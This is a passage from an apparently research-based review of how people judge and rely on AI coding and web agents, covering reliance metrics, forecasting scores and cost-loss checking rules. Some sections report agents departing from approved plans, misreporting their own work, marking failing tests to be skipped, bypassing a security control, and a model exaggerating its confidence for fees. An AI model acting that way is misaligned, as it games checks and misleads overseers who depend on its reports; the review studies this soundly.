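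Agents also don't always carry out the plans that people approve. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents that carried out a task in ways the user didn't expect. In 11.5% of the 6,623 failures they found, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. One user complained that after getting approval, the agent "quietly does something else". Because the 11.5% is a share of complaints, it doesn't measure how often agents depart from plans.

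### Reviewing finished work when the truth is known

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating something that should be true when the program reaches that point. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and reported similar confidence in both. If judging an assertion correct counts as accepting it, they accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, which gives a Peirce score of 0.23 and a d′ of 0.62. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

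In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each oversee a coding agent from start to finish on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic tests in two. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke a written requirement. In one of these, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

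Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Few of them had skipped checking altogether.

| How far participants got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more without any targeted check. The biggest loss came from vague checks, such as rerunning the provided example or asking the agent to check its own code. To expose the billing defect, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance was zero.

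After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the final code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or a 5 to 34 of the 43 tasks in which they had left the defect in place. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. After seeing their results, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28%, but their confidence barely changed. Part of that improvement probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary work because, as one participant remarked, the results revealed that the tasks contained traps.

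Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. These ratings averaged 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it. A reviewer's account of what they checked may therefore be a better guide to the result than their confidence.

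A recent failure may also make people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Dissanayake and colleagues concentrate on the defects, but calculating d′ also requires the rate at which participants rejected or needlessly rewrote correct code. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, provide both rates for the same people. They asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from an agent that searches the web. Each person judged four answers using the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and four using a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and showed the agent's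 assumptions. Half the answers were wrong. The published percentages and averages imply the counts in this table. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting an incorrect answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

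The new display raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, but it didn't help people catch any more errors. The entire gain came from people accepting two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary display. With the ordinary display, people were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones. That difference disappeared with the new display, so their confidence no longer helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The new display relied on the agent's own reasoning, so it showed a green tick beside a requirement even if the agent was wrong to believe it had met it. With only 12 people, the true differences could all be much larger or smaller.

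The Peirce scores here are 0.46 and 0.54, at least twice the score for the assertions. One likely reason is that participants could use a web browser and redo parts of the task, though some said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. In an earlier round with different displays, people often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, but the tasks differed between displays.

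In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten experienced researchers and developers each reviewed two cases of agent-written code changes in three formats. None of the 60 responses approved an unsafe change. But the reviewers made the right decision even with the plainest format, so the cases may have been too easy to reveal differences in judgement. The developers of the tool being tested ran the study.

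### Can users rely on an agent's own forecast?

Users who can't judge an agent's work directly could ask the agent how likely it is to have succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, another agent built on the same model reviewed the code and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last column below shows the Brier score from always giving the model's success rate as the estimate.

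| Model | Success rate | Average forecast | AUC | Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three sets of forecasts did far worse than always forecasting the base rate, and their AUCs were close to 0.5, which is what guessing would give. A user who accepted every piece of work with a forecast of 70% or more would have accepted 72% of the failures.

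Forecasts made before the work began had slightly higher AUCs (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), even though the forecasting agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing agent's confidence, much as it does people's. On one task, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. The reviewing agent gave the finished code an 82% chance, but the code was wrong. With 100 tasks, however, the differences in AUC could be due to chance.

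Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs improved calibration for all three models, but for different reasons. GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points for successful work and 12 points for failures, so they became less overconfident without separating successes from failures any better. Simple recalibration would have reduced the error much further. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell by 8 points for successes and 16 for failures, and the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, which would be a real gain in discrimination if it held up in a larger sample.

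More recent models do somewhat better. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their confidence after finishing each task. ("Reliability" here has the engineering sense of dependable behaviour.) They measured calibration as one minus the expected calibration error, and discrimination as AUC. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

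This doesn't necessarily contradict the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found. An agent that always reports around 85% confidence looks well calibrated on tasks where it succeeds 85% of the time and very overconfident on tasks where it succeeds 25% of the time. Higher accuracy could therefore improve calibration without the agent getting any better at predicting which tasks it will fail. The overall predictability score that Rabanser and colleagues use, one minus the Brier score, can also rise with accuracy alone once an agent succeeds more than half the time, because the Brier score's uncertainty term shrinks.

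Errors in the answer key can also make justified confidence look like overconfidence. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. On the full set, agents appeared worse calibrated because some of their confident, correct work was marked wrong. The same errors would make people's confidence in agents look too high.

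Forecasts can come from sources other than the agent's own report. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) uses features of the task, the underlying model and the software around it to predict whether an agent will succeed. Some of those features come from tests and reference solutions that a user with a new task wouldn't have. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) instead trains a simple statistical model to predict success from the agent's internal activity as it chooses each action. This requires access to the internals of the agent's underlying model, so users would need a company to offer the forecast as a feature.

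### When the agent benefits from sounding confident

An agent that could forecast its own success perfectly might still not report its forecast honestly. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse a game in which a user either does a task or pays an agent a fee to do it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. If the user delegates the task, the agent collects the fee even if it fails, but it may lose future fees if the user stops trusting it.

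They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game, so a fee-seeking agent would always have a reason to misreport. A user who believed every report would blame bad luck when the agent claimed high confidence and then failed, so the agent would lose nothing by exaggerating.

They tested a language model in the agent's role, telling it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks where it would probably succeed and 56% of those where it would probably fail. Its Peirce score for separating the two groups was 0.42, whereas an honest agent would have scored 1. They then gave it real multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which it had to estimate its own chance of success.

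| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence in right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or higher | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The incentive damaged both calibration and discrimination, and lowering the inflated reports would fix only the calibration. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, in the version with known chances, a user who trusted the model's reports would lose 68% of the benefit of delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover only 29% of that loss.

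These calculations used mathematical rules in place of human users, and the experiment gave the model an explicit incentive to exaggerate. It doesn't show that any commercial agent distorts its confidence for revenue, although Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar incentive. The experiment also implies that people who have learned what an agent's confidence figure means, as participants did in Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, might have to relearn it if the agent's incentives changed.

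### Agents' accounts of their work

Most users see no probability, only the agent's summary of what it did. In 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent misreported its own actions. One agent reported finishing all 15 files, but the user found one unfinished. Passing tests can also mislead. When another user asked an agent to make some failing tests pass, it marked them to be skipped.

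Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of 23 types of failure. Users tended to rate the more serious types, such as bypassing a security control, as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These ratings are opinions, and many came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. Failures that nobody noticed can't appear in the Reddit posts, so complaints there probably understate the problem.

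Before showing the examples, the researchers asked participants to describe a failure from memory. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. How often participants named a type of failure was unrelated to how many people had experienced it. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. People who judge an agent by the failures they remember are therefore likely to misjudge which mistakes it usually makes.

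## How do these scores compare with existing measures of appropriate reliance?

Researchers who study how people work with AI rarely use forecasters' scores. They usually measure appropriate reliance, meaning whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three main ways of measuring it. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, which counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, which compares people's answers before and after they see the advice. The remaining two took the "dominance" view, which uses the same before-and-after answers to estimate how strongly the AI sways people towards right or wrong answers.

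Twenty of the 22 studies recorded people's own answers before showing them the AI's. That was practical because most of the tasks were small classification problems, such as deciding whether a hotel review was fake or whether to approve a loan. People who delegate work to an agent seldom do it themselves first, so some of these measures don't transfer easily to agents.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

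The traditional measures are the two error rates of the acceptance table:

Over-reliance = incorrect work accepted / all incorrect work

Under-reliance = correct work rejected / all correct work

The user who accepted every task rated 0.7 or higher has an over-reliance of 24/30, or 0.80, and an under-reliance of 4/70, or 0.06. Over-reliance is the false-alarm rate, F, and under-reliance is 1 − H, where H is the hit rate. It follows that

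Peirce skill score = H − F = 1 − under-reliance − over-reliance

This gives 0.14, as before. A study that reports both rates has therefore measured discrimination, even if it doesn't use that term, and a reader can calculate d′ and the criterion from the published rates.

An over-reliance or under-reliance rate alone does not measure discrimination. A warning that made people reject more advice, both good and bad, would look like a success in a study that reported only over-reliance. Of the 13 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review that reported over-reliance, five did not report under-reliance.

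### Recording the user's own answer first

The traditional rates can't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. People who accept right advice may have recognised that it was right, or may have already reached the same answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adds an ethical reason for separating these cases. If a decision turns out wrong, it matters whether the AI's advice led the person to it or the person would have made the same mistake alone.

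They therefore had people answer, see the advice, and answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

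Suppose the user with 100 tasks had first done every task alone, and each task had only two possible answers. The table shows the possible outcomes and their names under each view, following the comparison in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024).

| User alone | Agent | User's final answer | Tasks | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
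|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 46 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
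| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The agent was right on 24 tasks that the user had got wrong, and the user switched to the agent's answer on 20 of them, so relative AI reliance is 20/24, or 0.83. The agent was wrong on 10 tasks that the user had got right, and the user kept their own answer on 6 of them, so relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 0.60. Neither measure counts the other 66 tasks, because the user and the agent agreed on them.

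For the 34 disagreements, relative AI reliance is the hit rate, and one minus relative self-reliance is the false-alarm rate. The user's Peirce score on these tasks is 0.83 − 0.40 = 0.43, and d′ is 1.22. Over all 100 tasks, the user's Peirce score is 0.14 and d′ is 0.74. The user scores much higher on the disagreements because they exclude the 20 mistakes that the user shared with the agent, none of which the user caught.

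"Over-reliance" also means different things in these measures. Schemmer and colleagues apply it only to the 4 tasks in which the user gave up a right answer, which makes the rate 4/10, or 0.40. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide the same 4 tasks by all 34 disagreements, which gives 0.12. Under the traditional definition, the rate was 0.80. Comparing over-reliance across studies therefore requires checking the denominator.

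### What drops out when the user and the agent agree

Leaving out the agreements helps when measuring how the agent influences people. The user accepted 24 incorrect outputs but gave up a right answer in only 4 of those cases. In the other 20, the user would have been wrong anyway. Neither the acceptance table nor the Brier score separates these two groups.

This is a loss if we want to know whether the user can stop the agent's mistakes. Suppose a second user behaves identically in every disagreement but also runs some tests that let them find and correct 10 of the 20 shared mistakes. Traditional over-reliance falls from 0.80 to 0.47, and the share of right final answers rises from 72% to 82%, but relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance don't change. Schemmer and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases because they consider finding an answer that neither side had at first to be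 collaboration, not reliance. But a large part of reviewing an agent's work is finding mistakes that the reviewer would also have made.

Dropping cases also leaves less data. Relative self-reliance in the example depends on only ten tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) criticize both relative measures for this reason.

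They also object that the combined measure, "appropriateness of reliance", can only be 0 or 1. But in the original paper, that term refers to the pair of rates, and only "appropriate reliance" is all-or-nothing. Schemmer and colleagues say a person achieves it when they do better with the AI than either could do alone. The user with 100 tasks meets that standard, because their final answers were right on 72 tasks, while the user alone was right on 56 and the agent on 70. Yet the user let through 24 of the agent's 30 mistakes.

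A perfect score on both relative measures is rarely possible, because some of an AI's errors have no visible pattern. Schemmer and colleagues note that if nobody could spot any of these errors, the most accurate policy would be to always follow an AI that is more accurate than the person and never follow one that is less accurate. Someone who sensibly followed a more accurate AI every time would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. Ziyang Guo and colleagues avoid penalizing such a person by using an ideal decision-maker as the benchmark.

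The main obstacle to using the relative measures for agents is that they require users to do the task first. People delegate tasks they don't have the time or skill to do, so this requirement removes most of the benefit. In open-ended work, the user and the agent can also both be wrong without agreeing, for example by writing different faulty code. The user might then replace their own code with the agent's, and neither relative measure would register the change. Rejecting the agent's bad code also doesn't produce good code, whereas rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one.

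A first answer is easier to get for a small decision within a larger task, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund. Even then, asking for it may change what people do next. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people rejected wrong advice mostly by sticking to their first answers. A user who hadn't given a first answer might behave differently.

### The dominance view

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, start from technological dominance, the influence that an AI system can exert on human judgement. They measure it with odds ratios that compare how often harmful and helpful outcomes occur. Let N be the number of cases, including agreements:

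Automation bias = [A/(N − A)] × [(N − K)/K]

Detrimental algorithmic aversion = [S/(N − S)] × [(N − C)/C]

Here A is the number of right answers that people abandoned for the AI's wrong ones, and K is the number of right answers they kept despite wrong advice. S is the number of wrong answers they kept despite right advice, and C is the number they corrected after right advice. A value above 1 means the harmful outcome was more common than the helpful one.

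For the user with 100 tasks, automation bias is (4/96) × (94/6), or 0.65, and detrimental algorithmic aversion is (4/96) × (80/20), or 0.17. These odds ratios add little information because they are close to the simple ratios 4/6 and 4/20, which follow from relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. Strangely, they also depend on the number of easy cases. If the same 34 disagreements had occurred among 1,000 tasks, detrimental algorithmic aversion would have been 0.20 instead of 0.17.

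Measures based on the dominance view have still revealed patterns that simple agreement would hide. Campagner and colleagues applied a larger set of these measures to four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed on up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence varied widely. For MRI scans, detrimental algorithmic aversion, which they rename self-anchoring bias, was 6.94, meaning that clinicians were far more likely to keep a wrong diagnosis than to replace it with the AI's correct one.

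### Why both relative rates are needed

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows how one of the two rates can mislead when reported without the other. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, before and after seeing an AI's advice. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of the advice people saw was right. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

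With advice alone, relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched in only 29.6% of disagreements when the advice was right (their relative AI reliance) and in 28.1% when it was wrong, which gives a Peirce score of 0.01. They were reluctant to change their minds and could barely tell good advice from bad.

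Explanations raised relative AI reliance to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance fell slightly, to 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people had not simply become readier to switch, because only the first change was statistically significant. That doesn't follow, because two changes can be similar in size even when only one is significant. Testing discrimination requires checking whether explanations increased switching more for right advice than for wrong advice.

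*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examines how explanations affect reliance on an AI whose advice draws on several kinds of data. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart. If most of the advice is right, the overall score can rise because people follow more of it, even if they judge it no better.

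Casolin and colleagues used both the relative rates and the dominance odds ratios in an experiment with 274 people. None of the explanations they tested improved any form of reliance compared with advice given without an explanation. Explanations that showed similar examples made the AI's predictions seem easier to interpret, but were associated with more reliance on wrong predictions.

### Reliance when errors follow a pattern

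The two relative rates don't depend directly on the AI's accuracy, because each one uses only cases where the advice was right or only cases where it was wrong. But they do depend on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 46 people, who diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person worked with two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. The researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so both appeared to be 50% accurate.

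| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Sum minus 1 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

With the dengue-heavy model, people kept more of their right answers but adopted very little of the right advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the model's bias and stopped relying on it. The bottom row, calculated from the averages, is the Peirce score for cases where the person and the AI disagreed, assuming everyone who changed their answer adopted the AI's. People did worse than chance on this measure with the dengue-heavy model, because they abandoned 25% of their right answers when the AI was wrong but adopted only 12% of its right answers when they were wrong themselves.

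Some of that apparent under-reliance may have been reasonable. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Much of the dengue-heavy model's correct advice was probably "dengue", so anyone who took the instructions seriously had a good reason to reject it. With three diseases to choose from, people could also have switched from their first answer to one the AI hadn't suggested.

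### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Several simpler measures describe reliance without assessing whether it was justified. Eight of the 22 studies in the review reported the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. In the example it is 90/100, the same as the acceptance rate. It equals H times the agent's accuracy plus F times the agent's error rate, so it changes when the agent improves, even if the user treats good and bad work as before.

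Eight studies also reported the switch fraction:

Switch fraction = changes to match the AI's answer / all initial disagreements

The user switched to the agent's answer in 24 of 34 disagreements, or 71%. With the same relative rates, this switch rate could range from 40%, if the agent were wrong in every disagreement, to 83%, if it were right in every one. The switch rate measures the agent's influence on the user, but not whether that influence is good.

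Five studies measured accuracy only after an initial disagreement. The user was right on 26 of the 34 disagreements, or 76%. This figure accounts for correctness, but it mixes the two relative rates in proportions that depend on how often each side is right.

Weight of advice does a similar job for numerical estimates:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

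Suppose a manager expects a project to take 10 weeks, an agent estimates 20, and the manager settles on 14. The weight of advice is the manager's 4-week shift divided by the 10-week gap between the two estimates, or 0.4. The formula doesn't account for direction, so a manager who moved away from the agent's estimate, from 10 weeks to 6, would also score 0.4. It also doesn't account for how long the project actually takes, and a high weight is desirable only if the advice is better than the person's own estimate. Campagner and colleagues point out that the measure isn't informative for yes-or-no answers. When the person and the agent disagree, it is 1 if the person switches and 0 if they don't, so its average over the disagreements is the fraction in which the person switched.

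### Earlier attempts to score calibration

These measures all concern reliance, but researchers who studied automation had tried to score trust itself before AI advice became common. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) looked for a link between people's trust calibration and their performance with an automated aid for screening bags. According to the survey by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues varied the aid's accuracy and measured "trust sensitivity", which is how much a person's trust changes with the aid's accuracy.

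Trust sensitivity is close to what Lee and See call resolution, and neither measures whether trust is at the right level. If an aid improves from 60% to 90% accuracy, a user whose trust rises from 20% to 50% is as sensitive as one whose trust matches the aid's accuracy throughout, but trusts the aid far too little at both times. Merritt and colleagues recognised a related problem, that very sensitive people might overreact to changes and so rely on the automation badly. Trust sensitivity also compares periods or systems, so it can't show whether a user knows which individual outputs are wrong.

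Failure detection, another measure from the same study, applies to individual outputs. Campagner and colleagues describe it as the percentage of correct disagreements with the automation divided by the percentage of incorrect ones. The user with 100 tasks rejected 20% of the incorrect work and 5.7% of the correct work, so the ratio is 3.5. If the same user accepted only tasks rated 0.9, those figures would be 60% and 31%. The ratio would fall to 1.9, even though the user would catch three times as many mistakes and d′ would stay the same.

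Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate trust in automation. Most of the studies compared trust in a more accurate system with trust in a less accurate one, and counted higher trust in the better system as calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this measure is only relative. If people rate their trust in one system 6 out of 7 and in another 4 out of 7, the order may be right, but nobody can tell whether 4 is too high for a system that is right 60% of the time.

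Eighteen of the studies instead compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or hand the images to an automated aid. The researchers calculated the best number to hand over and treated anything above it as overtrust. But participants may have handed over too many because they wanted less work, whatever they believed about the aid.

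Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose measuring trust, reliance and capability on comparable numerical scales. In their planned experiment, players work on a sorting game with an automated partner that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. Players choose how much work to delegate and regularly rate their trust. This would show more directly whether people delegate too much or too little. However, the partner never sorts a piece wrongly, so the game can't test whether players recognise mistakes.

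### Choosing a measure

Forecasting scores solve the problem that Wischnewski and colleagues identify, because a stated probability and an observed frequency are on the same scale. They also don't require an initial answer.

The established measures have the advantage of recording what people do, so users don't have to put a number on their beliefs. They also keep over-reliance and under-reliance separate, whereas d′ combines them, and the separation is useful when one kind of error does more damage than the other. Only measures that use a person's first answer can show whether an agent changes people's minds for better or worse. A user who already knew every answer could get a perfect Brier score for rating an agent's work while gaining nothing from the agent.

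For most agent work, reporting over-reliance and under-reliance together is the best starting point, since they need the least data and already measure discrimination, which is whether people rely on the agent more when it is right than when it is wrong. Asking people to state their confidence makes it possible to measure calibration too. Recording people's own answers before they see the agent's is worth the extra effort mainly in experiments about influence, on tasks small enough for people to do alone.

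A "no" in the table's third column assumes that the agent's accuracy changes but its correct and incorrect work stay as easy to recognise as before.

| Measure | Data needed | Sensitive to the base rate? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance and under-reliance together | Acceptance, correctness | No | Discrimination |
| Over-reliance or under-reliance alone | Acceptance, correctness | No | None of the three; mixes discrimination with readiness to accept |
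| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together | First answer, agent's answer, final answer, correctness | No | Influence, and discrimination within disagreements |
| Dominance odds ratios | First answer, agent's answer, final answer, correctness | Slightly | Influence |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | First answer, agent's answer, final answer, correctness | Yes | Influence and discrimination, mixed |
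| Agreement fraction | Agent's answer, final answer | Yes | None of the three |
| Switch fraction | First answer, agent's answer, final answer | Yes | Influence |
| Weight of advice | Numerical first estimate, advice, final estimate | Yes | Influence |
| Failure detection | Acceptance, correctness | No | Discrimination, but varies with strictness |
| Trust sensitivity | Trust ratings at several known levels of accuracy | Needs the base rate to vary | Whether trust follows accuracy, not whether its level is right |
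| Brier score | Stated confidence, correctness | Yes | Calibration and discrimination, mixed |
| Reliability | Stated confidence, correctness | Yes | Calibration |
| Resolution | Stated confidence, correctness | Yes | Discrimination |
| AUC | Stated confidence, correctness | No | Discrimination |
| d′ and criterion | Acceptance, correctness | No | Discrimination, with strictness reported separately |

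## How should the costs of errors and of checking enter the score?

None of these measures accounts for how much harm an error causes or how much effort it takes to check for one. A person who lets ten bad commands through gets the same over-reliance rate whether the commands misnamed some files or deleted a customer database. Meteorologists address a similar problem with the cost-loss model, which estimates what a forecast is worth to someone who has to act on it.

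### The cost-loss model

Suppose a fruit grower can heat an orchard for $200 a night, and a frost would otherwise destroy $1,000 of fruit. If the probability of frost is q, doing nothing costs $1,000 × q on average, so heating is cheaper whenever q is above 200/1,000, or 20%. In general, people should protect themselves when

probability of harm > C/L

where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss it prevents. This is a simple case of statistical decision theory, which Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, illustrates with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing, so it can make sense to take one even when rain is unlikely.

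For an agent's work, protection means checking. C is the cost of a check, L is the loss from an error that slips through, and a person should check when

chance of error > C/L

A user should check an agent's work whenever their confidence in it is below 1 − C/L, where C is the cost of checking and L is the loss from an undetected error. If a developer needs 3 minutes to read a code change and would lose an hour to an undetected bug, C/L is 0.05, and they should read every change they are less than 95% sure of. If they would lose only 5 minutes, C/L is 0.6, and they should read only changes they are less than 40% sure of.

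### When checks miss errors

The rule assumes that checking always finds and fixes the error, but checks often fail. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

If a check catches a share d of errors, the rule becomes

chance of error > C/(d × L)

A developer whose ratio of checking cost to error cost is 0.05, and whose reading catches half the bugs, should read only changes they are less than 90% sure of. A weaker check should be used less because each use prevents less damage, even though more danger remains afterward. When errors are severe and the available check is poor, the person needs a better check or shouldn't give the agent that task.

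A check can also lead someone to reject correct work. If this happens to a share f of the correct work, with a loss of R each time, the threshold rises to (C + fR)/(dL + fR). For the same developer, wrongly rejecting 10% of good changes and losing 20 minutes each time would raise the threshold from 10% to about 16%.

People can often choose between a glance and a thorough check. Suppose a missed error costs 1, a glance costs 0.05 and catches 30% of errors, and a thorough check costs 0.35 and catches all of them. A glance is better than not checking when the chance of error is above 0.05/0.30, or 17%. The thorough check costs 0.30 more than a glance and catches the other 70%, so it is better than a glance only when the chance of error is above 0.30/0.70, or 43%.

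### What one user's confidence is worth

We can now use costs to score the user who rated their confidence in 100 tasks as 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5. Suppose each missed error costs 1, and each check costs 0.35 and always works. The user should then check any task with a confidence below 0.65.

| Policy | Tasks checked | Cost of checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
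| Check everything | 100 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Act on stated confidence | 10 | 3.5 | 24 | 27.5 |
| Act on recalibrated confidence | 40 | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Perfect knowledge | 30 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |

A user who acts on stated confidence checks only the ten tasks rated 0.5. Recalibration lowers the three ratings to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the user also checks the 30 tasks originally rated 0.7. Even someone with perfect knowledge incurs the cost of 30 checks, because C includes the cost of fixing the error.

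Relative economic value compares the user's saving with the largest possible saving:

Relative economic value = (cost of best fixed policy − user's cost) / (cost of best fixed policy − cost with perfect knowledge)

The best fixed policy is to accept everything or check everything, whichever has the lower cost. Here that cost is 30. Acting on stated confidence has a value of (30 − 27.5)/(30 − 10.5), or about 0.13. Recalibration raises this to (30 − 26)/19.5, or about 0.21. If the value were negative, the user would do better to ignore their own confidence.

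Recalibration increases the saving from 2.5 to 4. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss from using a signal optimally. By that definition, the user's ratings have a value of 4, and the user loses 1.5 of that value by being overconfident.

When C/L equals the share of work that is incorrect, here 0.30, relative economic value equals the Peirce skill score from the acceptance table, with checking counted as rejecting. Checking the ten tasks rated 0.5 then has a value of 0.14, and checking all 40 tasks rated below 0.9 has a value of 0.29, matching the two Peirce scores calculated earlier.

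### Where miscalibration costs something

The same user's overconfidence does no harm at some ratios and a lot of harm at others.

| C/L | Best fixed policy | Stated confidence | Recalibrated confidence | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 22 | 22 | 7.5 |
| 0.35 | 30 | 27.5 | 26 | 10.5 |
| 0.45 | 30 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.55 | 30 | 30 | 29.5 | 16.5 |

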